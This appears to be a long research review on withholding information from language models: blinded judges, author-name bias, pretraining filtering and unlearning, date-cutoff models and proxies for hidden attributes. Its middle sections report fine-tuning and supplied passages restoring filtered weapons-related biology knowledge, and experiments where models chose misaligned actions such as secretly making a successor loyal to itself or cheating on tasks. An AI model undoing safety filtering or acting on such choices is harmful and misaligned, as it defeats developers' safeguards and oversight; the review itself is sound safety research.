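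A designer who only wants a blind decision can have software redact the case, run the model once and use that answer, without letting the informed model decide whether to accept it. Having the informed model consult a copy that sees only the redacted case makes more sense when the removed information may justify a different answer. It also leaves a record of each disagreement.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old models by late 2026, but a larger model will not necessarily be better at predicting how it would behave in other circumstances. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured models' behaviour in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict it. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but predictions about capable AI agents in general matched the models' behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Frontier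 models showed no detectable advantage in predicting their own behaviour in particular. The study did not ask models to disregard a fact, so it is only indirect evidence about simulated ignorance.

### Author names shown to model reviewers

Several experiments have given models the same research paper under different authors' names. Howell and colleagues presented ten papers from a leading journal under 40 invented names and four universities, and collected 402,500 responses from the July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. As a reviewer, the model recommended rejection about 6.7% of the time. Showing an author lowered this rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with an anonymous paper. The model recommended rejecting papers from less prestigious universities half a percentage point more often than papers from Harvard and Stanford, and scored their quality up to 1% lower.

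The difference between named and anonymous papers was larger than the difference between universities. Similarly, models in Popov's experiment often gave unlabelled files lower marks than files with a person's name. A journal that hides only some authors' names from a model could therefore put the anonymous papers at a disadvantage.

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 on 330 economics papers. The models rated each paper in an anonymous version, under 20 different author names and under six universities. On a six-point scale, GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a top male economist. This was larger than its gap between papers from journals ranked 51 to 75 and those from the top 25. Gemma and Llama also favoured famous authors, but Claude did not. All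 four models favoured MIT and Harvard.

Random names without a university had no clear effect in this experiment, but Howell and colleagues found that naming an author helped. They always gave their invented authors a university, which may explain part of the difference.

Reviewers usually give whole-number scores, which can hide small preferences. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, compared eight highly ranked universities with eight lower-ranked ones on 252 machine learning papers and nine models. For seven of the models, they could also calculate an expected rating from the probability of each score:

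Σ r × P(r)

Here r is a possible rating and P(r) is its probability. If a model gives a paper a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7, the expected rating is 6.3. Changing the university might lower it to 6.2, though the model would still most likely print a 6.

For accepted papers, the printed scores of one small model, Ministral 8B, were tied in 94% of comparisons, but its expected ratings favoured the higher-ranked university in 69% and the lower-ranked one in 27%. Because these percentages count even tiny differences, they show a consistent direction but don't establish a large effect. For rejected papers, the printed scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite favoured the higher-ranked university in 27% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 8%. One of Gemini's reviews included the claim that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".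 The effects of gender were smaller and varied in direction between models.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no effect of author identity on scores or error detection. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.43 to anonymous papers, 7.44 to those with prestigious authors and 7.38 to those with less prestigious authors. Pixtral-Large gave 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. The gap between more and less prestigious authors is under 1% for both models, about the same as the gap in quality scores that Howell and colleagues detected with a far larger sample. The studies' results may therefore differ less in the size of the effect than in whether it is distinguishable from chance.

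All the models in these four studies date from 2024 or early 2025, even in the study from August 2026. Identity still affects at least one newer model. In Popov's experiment, a name in the filename changed the marks Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave.

Some evidence suggests that models can judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also gave their four models 1,000 anonymous papers from 100 ranked journals, and all four tended to give higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals. They did not repeat the test with the authors' names included, so it does not show whether blinding made the ratings more or less accurate.

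### Disguising who wrote an answer

A model judging its own answer against another model's can often recognise its own writing, even without labels, and tends to prefer it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested whether disguising the writing would reduce this preference. The five judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3, all released between mid-2024 and spring 2025.

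The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Mahbub and Feng kept pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and asked each judge to pick the better answer twice, with the order reversed the second time. The stronger judges overrated their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave the better answer in 66% of its comparisons with other models, but chose its own answer in 73%.

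Judges were more likely to choose a wrong answer of their own when they recognised it as theirs (a correlation of 0.63). A third model replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the other model's correct answer more often. This improvement came mainly from disguising the author, since the same edits had much less effect on judges comparing two answers by other models, and people rated the original and edited answers as equal in quality.

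Mahbub and Feng tried a fuller disguise by having each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Contrary to their expectation, the judges recognised and preferred their own answers more often than with no disguise at all. With the difference in style gone, the judges seem to have relied on which answer they agreed with.

In a further test, Mahbub and Feng paired each model's choice with the other's explanation. The three stronger judges became more likely to accept the other model's correct choice when it came with an explanation they had written. Style and agreement can therefore both produce self-preference. A designer can disguise a judge's style, but the judge's assessment of which answer is correct comes from its weights and the question, and it needs that assessment to judge. Using a different model as the judge avoids direct self-preference,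 but that model may make the same mistakes as the first.

### What a judge model loses

Hiding an answer's author from a judge is different from hiding the material the judge needs to check the answer. In one example, someone asks an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant finds three passages, one of which gives a price per square foot, but replies that they don't contain enough information. A judge that sees only the reply finds nothing wrong, but the same judge spots the mistake when it can also read the passages.

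The example comes from Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, who give a formal condition for what a judge can do without. Let w be the material that an answer y has to respect, a(y, w) the correct verdict on the answer, and h(w) the part of the material that the judge sees. The judge has enough to go on if

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y

If two situations look the same to the judge, every answer must deserve the same verdict in both. Hiding a paper's author usually meets this condition, because the paper deserves the same verdict whoever wrote it. Hiding the passage about prices does not meet it, because the verdict an answer deserves can depend on what the passage says.

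Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges of 1,100 claims, with and without the documents the claims were based on. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so chance is 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Using a better model did not make up for the missing documents, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

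A poorly informed judge can do more harm when another model acts on its criticism. In one experiment, two small models wrote 1,080 responses to requests with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash then criticised the responses, and the small models revised them once. The blind judge saw neither the request nor its requirements.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
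|---|---|
| Judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| No criticism, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Judge that also saw the request | 88% |
| Exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

Before any revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements. The blind judge's criticism led the models to fix 90 failures but violate 331 requirements they had already met. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the request but not requirements such as format and length, as if the writing model had received those in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points.

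On factual questions, criticism from a blind judge, one without the source material, lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%, but asking the model to revise without any criticism also lowered it, to 74%. On arithmetic, asking for a revision without criticism hurt performance more than the blind judge did. The blind judge's criticism was clearly worse than no criticism only on the task with checkable requirements.

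Giving a judge more material did not always help. For news summaries, a judge with the original article had a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a correct human-written summary lowered this to 0.618, because the judge began to flag accurate sentences that the human summary did not include. On questions with a single correct answer, providing that answer helped. A judge shown only the 11% of the source most relevant to an answer kept 98% of its ability to find errors but raised slightly more false alarms.

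Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the threshold they had set. Their measurements are therefore a better guide than their theory to how much a judge needs to see. A designer can remove a lot of material from a judge's context, but has to test what to remove for each task.

### Hiding a fact until the first judgement is on record

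When information could bias a decision but is still needed to make it, a designer can withhold it from the model until the model has recorded a first judgement.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used this order to check clinical notes. Some doctors use AI software that turns a recorded consultation into a note for the patient's file, and a judge model can compare the note with the transcript. The researchers made notes with known errors and gave them to eight simple judges built on a GPT-family model. When a note contained added or altered information, these judges scored it lower than a correct version 79 to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a note left something out, they scored it lower only 50 to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

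The researchers' pipeline first lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without access to the note. It then grades how serious it would be to omit each fact, checks whether the note includes it, and flags the note if a critical fact is missing. A model that had already read the note might base its list on the note's contents and miss the same facts the note omitted, such as an allergy.

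| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline that lists facts before seeing the note | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts with both texts in view | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt could see the note from the start and still found more omissions than the pipeline, but it also raised more false alarms. It had a larger reasoning budget too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the note. In another test, the researchers gave a simple judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score. Adding the list produced about a third of the pipeline's improvement over the simple judge, and the researchers attribute the rest to separate verdicts on each fact. The experiment is good evidence for listing facts and checking them one by one, but it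 does not show that the order matters.

The judge had to see the note eventually, because the judge's task was to check it. An author's name can stay hidden throughout if it has no bearing on the verdict. A previous examiner's mark may anchor a second examiner, but it can also reveal a mistake, so the second examiner can record a mark before seeing the first one and then explain any change. Prosecutors in some offices review cases in two stages for a similar reason. A first judgement can also be hard to change. The conference reviewers whom Shah studied rarely revised their scores after learning who the authors were.

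A fresh copy of a model can make the blind judgement even after another copy has seen everything, so that judgement does not have to come first. Software should save it where the informed copy cannot change it.

Recording a blind first judgement does not make the final decision blind, because the model can override it, as GPT-4.1 did with its own copy's judgement. If the law forbids the use of a fact, the designer should keep the blind answer and never show that fact to the model that decides. If the fact is merely likely to bias the model, the designer can reveal it, let the model revise the blind answer, and compare the two answers to see how often the fact changed the result and in whose favour.

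## Experiments that remove information from a model's training

To remove a whole subject from a model's knowledge, such as the biology that could help someone make a weapon, a developer has to change the training data or the trained model, not just the model's context. Most experiments that do this concern dangerous knowledge, but researchers have used similar methods to run fair tests of forecasting and to make models less likely to misbehave.

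### How data filtering works

The developer first has to define the unwanted knowledge well enough for software to recognise it. In *Deep Ignorance*, a project by EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. They used a language model to extract a list of telltale terms, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. About 8% of the training documents did.

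The developer can discard every flagged document or first check each one with a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues discarded them all in the main stage of training. In a shorter final stage they tried both approaches, and using the classifier reduced the share of the data they removed from about 9% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

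The researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered data, and trained a comparison model of the same design on the same amount of unfiltered text. Without the comparison model, they could not have told whether a model lacked a fact because of the filter or because a model of that size would never have learned it.

Filtering whole documents is crude, because an article about indoor farming may include one sentence about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention an early language model that picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and predicts. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. With token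 filtering, the loss is

L = −Σ mᵢ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here mᵢ is 1 for an ordinary token and 0 for an unwanted one. Masking alone leaves the unwanted tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Rathi and Radford also tried removal, which replaces each unwanted token in the input with a placeholder.

### What filtered models no longer know

O'Brien and colleagues tested the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* on multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they added a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense. However, an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data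 scored only about 50% on the standard questions, so the filter had little knowledge to remove.

Anthropic's experiment removed less. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and lowered a model's accuracy on related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the share of the model's knowledge that survived was

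(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The filter cut the model's above-chance score on the weapons questions by about a third, with no significant drop in its performance on harmless tests. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized. They also had a much larger model check the documents that their classifier flagged. The larger model had recognised harmful documents best in a test on artificial examples, but the two-step filter slightly increased the trained model's score on the weapons questions. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model trained on the filtered data.

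Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping knowledge of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but not of more distant subjects.

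These results depended on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but then the model gets worse at everything else.

Some pairs of subjects overlap more than medicine and biology do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems. Nobody yet knows how well filtering training data can limit a model's skill at attack without also damaging its skill at defense. It is also unclear whether a model could acquire a dangerous ability from documents that are each harmless on their own.

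### Why unlearned knowledge returns

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, can teach a filtered model what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of the unwanted biology over 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. They also point out that the material and test questions they used originally cost more than $200,000 to compile, so the supply of good text may limit an attacker more than computing power does.

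In Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a common unlearning method, the developer trains the finished model further so that unwanted text produces random internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. A related method, circuit breaking, also scrambles how the model processes unwanted text. Both can look very effective at first. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking suppressed the unwanted biology knowledge better than filtering.

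When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, the effect of circuit breaking quickly disappeared, but the filtered models regained nothing. *BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning, reports that harmless fine-tuning can restore some of the lost knowledge, and restores more when the new text overlaps with what the model was supposed to forget. Since the fine-tuning text does not contain the missing facts, they must still have been in the weights.

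Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that stops the model from using them, and a little more training can remove the wrapper. A model that never had the knowledge has to learn it from scratch. Unlearning by fine-tuning is therefore more like an instruction to disregard a fact than like true ignorance.

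Filtering is not always much harder to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to about a billion parameters on data without medical documents, then fine-tuned them on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tried adding suppression, which means interrupting training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. These are the results for their largest models, with losses compared to the unfiltered model's:

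| Method | Tokens needed to undo it | Rise in loss, medical questions | Rise in loss, biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning by RMU | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Unlearning worsened the model's answers on medicine the most, but undoing it took only slightly more text than undoing filtering alone. Undoing suppression took about 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone. All four methods also made the model worse at biology, which Glarou and Jaggi were trying to preserve.

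The experiment in the first row and *Deep Ignorance* measured different things, so their figures of 0.10 million and 305 million tokens don't necessarily contradict each other. The first measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve just because the model picks up their format and vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions. The models and subjects also differed. A claim that a model resists retraining therefore means little unless it specifies the test that the retrained model had to pass.

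Suppression is also not strictly deliberate ignorance, because the model does process the unwanted documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried rewriting the biology documents to contain false information and training filtered models on them. This was less successful than suppression and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because it familiarised them with the subject.

### Facts that return through the context

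A model that never learned a fact in training can still use it after reading it in a passage. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the biology filtered out of the training data and, with each one, gave the models a passage containing the answer. The filtered models performed well. Filtering had kept the facts out of their weights but left them able to understand a scientific text.

Circuit breaking did better here because it made models bad at processing the subject even when the supplied passages contained the answer. Models that combined it with filtering resisted fine-tuning and supplied passages separately, but no model resisted the two attacks together.

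If a user has to supply the passage, the model tells them little beyond what they could have read themselves. An agent that searches the web is more dangerous, because it may find and combine documents that the user would not have known to look for. Rathi and Radford add that much larger models might learn a removed subject from a few examples that the filter missed or that turn up in a search. They still expect filtering to help, because a model that has to work out a dangerous answer step by step gives monitoring software more to detect.

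The same limitation is useful when the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a database of the missing material only for trusted users. A vetted vaccine researcher could then get help that the company withholds from the public, and the company could withdraw that access without retraining the model.

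### Models trained only on older text

The forecasting experiment by Li and colleagues showed that models cannot reliably avoid using information about past events from their training data. Training a model only on text from before those events keeps that information out of the model.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, since a page collected in 2015 can't describe anything later. Teaching the models to follow instructions was harder, because people or recent AI models write most of the examples used for this and may include later knowledge. They had a recent model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, using only words from the document and common connecting words, and a program rejected any that used other words. A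 recent model still chose the documents, so its choices could reflect some hindsight.

They then measured how much hindsight improves apparent skill. The models read about 61,000 news headlines about companies and judged whether each was good or bad for the share price. A simulated investor bought the shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. When a model trained only on text up to the previous year judged each headline, the investor earned a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 3.20. When the newest model judged all the headlines, including those from years it had already read about, the ratio was 3.65.

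Some of that difference may have another cause, because models with later cutoffs also did slightly better on general tests. Yan and colleagues think data quality is unlikely to explain it, since they trained every model from scratch on about the same amount of text.

Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are weak forecasters. The newest DatedGPT model matched other models of its size, but scored 24% on a broad test of academic knowledge where guessing would score 25%. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, therefore treat the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound on how predictable events were. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) calls training on dated text a secure way to keep later information out of a model, but notes that it takes a lot of computing power and works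 only with documents that have clear dates.

Larger point-in-time models are narrowing the gap with ordinary models. The four-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) came close to ordinary models of similar size on some common-sense tests. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it could write the decoding half of a simple cipher program by changing an addition to a subtraction. Its training text contained no modern code, so this task is a cleaner test of reasoning than it would be for a model trained on the web.

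A model that lacks a fact does not necessarily detect the gap. When someone asked the newest DatedGPT model about Claude Code, a product released after the model's training cutoff, it made up an answer. A filtered model may need separate training to respond that it lacks the information.

### Filtering text about misbehaving AI

The training data for language models includes a great deal of fiction and safety research about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. Alexander Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, argued that training a model to predict such text may make it more likely to behave that way. He proposed that AI companies test this and, if it proved true, filter the text or balance it with other material.

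Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the test on models of 6.9 billion parameters. One model learned from ordinary data, and another from data without most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. Two more learned from the ordinary data plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then described situations to each model as an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

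| Training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The artificial documents described situations like those in the article questions, so the textbook questions are the fairer test. Filtering improved results on both sets of questions, but adding good examples improved them much more. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered training data hardly ever showed an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas many of the added documents showed one considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

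With two options, a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary model's 45% is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to act like a villain; it may simply have had no strong preference. The test also measured only hypothetical choices by small models, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. After all the models had received the same further training, average scores on general tests were modestly lower for the filtered model (48%) and the one with good examples throughout its training (45%) than for the ordinary model (49%).

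One objection is that a capable model will learn about deceptive AI anyway, by reading about it later or working out the idea for itself. Turner replies that the aim is to influence what the model tends to do, not to keep a secret from it. A developer who trains a model on more mathematics than code is likewise not hiding code from it. Results from Tice and colleagues support this reply. The model trained on good examples had also read all the ordinary stories about dangerous AI, yet it chose the misaligned action least often.

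Christiano's objection to security through obscurity is stronger when the developer does want to keep a secret. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be important for detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model infer when someone is watching. But an agent with web access could look them up.

Another objection is that later training matters far more than what a model has read. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that Claude behaves like the assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. It also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which a model became more likely to cheat on tasks after training on invented documents that described Claude as a cheat. Some simple further training on the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

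Tice and colleagues found that a difference remained after both models received identical further training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose early training included good examples. But the further training dealt mainly with dangerous requests and toxic language, not with deception or power-seeking. A developer who trained directly against those behaviours might close much of the gap, so the experiment does not establish how much early training data would matter in a commercial model.

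### When a model needs to have seen bad examples

Surprisingly, after the further training, the model that had been trained on extra stories about AI behaving badly made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. This is possibly because it had a clearer representation of the behaviour that the further training was meant to discourage.

Studies of toxic language have had similar results. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments by Kenneth Li and colleagues and experiments in *Safety Pretraining* by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025). Both groups trained models on data with and without toxic or harmful material, then gave them safety training. Some of the models trained without this material were easier to trick into giving harmful answers than those trained with it. To avoid this, a developer can keep some of the harmful material and add context that teaches the model how to respond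 to it.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction between technical facts and behavioural tendencies that would reconcile this with their own results. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove it. A model can develop rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, from ordinary text because neither requires special knowledge. Filtering then leaves the tendency in place but removes examples that would help the model recognise it. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

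*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced some unsafe images after a filter had removed from their training data every image it judged unsafe. Stricter filters did not eliminate the problem, and fine-tuning on only safe images made it worse.

Removing knowledge can also affect how well a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

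Rathi and Radford think token removal made the task easy because the model only had to distinguish words it had learned from words it had not. But this difference gave it little basis for distinguishing one medical subject from another. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one of these subjects and refuse the other would have to leave it some knowledge of both.

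## Experiments on whether models infer what was hidden

Deleting a fact from a case file or a training set leaves behind the information that correlates with it. A language model has learned many of these correlations, so it can sometimes infer the fact from what remains. Even a model that doesn't infer the fact may respond to the correlated information much as it would have responded to the fact.

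### How proxies reveal a hidden fact

Suppose job applicants come from two groups of equal size, A and B, and 70% of group A but 30% of group B mention a certain hobby. An employer who can't see an applicant's group can guess A if the application mentions the hobby and B if it doesn't, and will be right 70% of the time.

Weak proxies become stronger in combination. If three features each have this 70–30 split and are independent within each group, the odds that an applicant with all three belongs to group A are

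(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1

When all three features point the same way, the employer's guess is right about 93% of the time, but this happens for only 37% of applicants. For the others, the features split two to one and the guess is again only 70% reliable, so the employer is right about 78% of the time overall. With eleven such features, the overall figure is 92%. Real features overlap, so each new one adds less than in this example, but a CV or an essay contains far more than eleven.

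Proxies can also affect a decision without anyone guessing a group. Suppose past examiners gave group A ten points more than group B for equally good work, and a developer trains a model to reproduce their scores without giving it the group labels. The most accurate model will add seven points for applicants who mention the hobby, because 70% of them belong to group A, and three points for everyone else. Group A then averages 1.6 points more than group B. With three such features, the gap is 3.7 points. Deleting the labels has reduced the bias but not removed it, and members of group A who lack the hobby are now penalized too.

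In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues called the practice of ignoring attributes such as sex or race "fairness through blindness". Computer scientists now usually call it "fairness through unawareness". It fails when other data contain a "redundant encoding" of the attribute, meaning information that can substitute for it almost as well. For example, deleting the Facebook fields for a user's sex and the sex they are interested in would almost certainly not hide that the user is gay, because months or years of online activity can reveal it. In redlining, an older example, a lender that refuses to lend in certain neighbourhoods can exclude a racial group without recording anyone's race.

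Dwork and colleagues add that a redundant encoding can lead to discrimination even if nobody has recognised it. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by deleting the known proxies too.

### A health algorithm that never saw race

The medical algorithm that Hertwig and colleagues discuss is the best-known case of a race-blind system that reproduced a racial gap. Hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care, but it underestimated Black patients' needs because it ranked people by expected healthcare costs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites these figures.

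The fault in this algorithm was the choice of what to predict, and it did not depend on inferring anyone's race. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. If two patients are equally ill, but one will receive $10,000 of care and the other $7,000, even a perfect forecast of costs ranks the first patient higher. Adding each patient's race as an input could only have made the forecast of the lower spending more accurate.

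The remedy was therefore to change the target. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that predicted risk more fairly and accurately. They had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the gap may be a different size elsewhere. They could measure the gap only because they had records of the patients' race, which the algorithm did not use.

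### What models infer from ordinary writing

Most text contains more clues about its writer than a table of costs does. In an early test for *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked the models to infer the users' personal attributes. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the data as 520 profiles labelled by hand with eight attributes: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The best models had the right answer among their first three guesses about 95% of the time.

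Because people supplied the labels, the test mainly shows that a model can match a careful human reader. The models were 240 times as fast as people and cost about a hundredth as much. Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through software that removes identifying details, but found that this did not protect the users effectively. Such software can delete a city's name but leave a remark about the local tram or the price of a flat, which may still reveal the city.

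Dialect can indicate a writer's race even when the text is about something else. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models pairs of texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the speakers without mentioning race, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical criminal cases, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death.

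The same models described African Americans much more positively when Hofmann and colleagues asked about them directly. Training had apparently taught the models to be careful when a prompt mentioned race, but not when it only contained a dialect. Deleting the word "Black" from a file could therefore make a model less careful while leaving in the dialect that biases it.

Models can also identify individuals. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), an agent with internet access worked out the real identities of pseudonymous users of the technology forum Hacker News and of some participants in Anthropic's research interviews. A more controlled test used a system built to match two collections of text by the same pseudonymous people. The system extracted clues about each person, searched for similar profiles, and then reasoned about the best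 candidates. At its best, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none of the true matches.

Lermen and colleagues designed that system to identify people. A model that grades an essay is not asked to identify the writer and usually has no collection of profiles to search. But an agent with web access that reviews a paper has most of the tools it would need, and Howell and colleagues found that a small model could identify who wrote some papers from memory alone.

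In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 neutral CVs suited to jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. The versions indicated four ethnicities and two genders only through languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities, which usually remain on a CV after someone deletes the name. Models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. These details could also change the hiring outcome. Asking the models to explain their decisions may have made the bias worse.

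German makes gender harder to hide because the word for a teacher or an engineer usually has a masculine and a feminine form. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) had models write German CVs from anonymised profiles supplied by a job-matching company. The researchers could still recover gender from the CVs after anonymising the text and making it gender-neutral, and they found linguistic signs of gender in the output of every model family they tested. An employer who uses a model to rewrite applications in a uniform style may therefore still pass on the information the rewriting was meant to hide.

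### Inferring a fact and acting on it

A model that can guess an applicant's gender does not necessarily use that guess in its decisions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) directly measured how signals of gender and of race or ethnicity affect decisions. They filled in each of 2,484 anonymised CVs in twelve ways, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions of each CV had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name and title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and descriptive words with masculine or feminine associations.

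Titles and pronouns in the text revealed gender, so the models did not have to guess it. The average salary they estimated was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version than for the female version, or about $590 to $1,690 on a salary of $60,000. The gap was small, but it favoured men in all ten combinations of model and assigned role, and within every racial group. Differences between racial groups were less consistent across models. A fact that a model can identify almost perfectly may therefore have only a modest effect on its decision.

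Redaction might reduce this effect without eliminating it. If a model guessed gender correctly for 80% of redacted CVs and treated every guess as certain, it would give the male figure to 80% of the men and 20% of the women. That would preserve 60% of the original gap, reducing a 2.82% gap to about 1.7%. A model that allowed for uncertainty in its guesses would preserve less of the gap.

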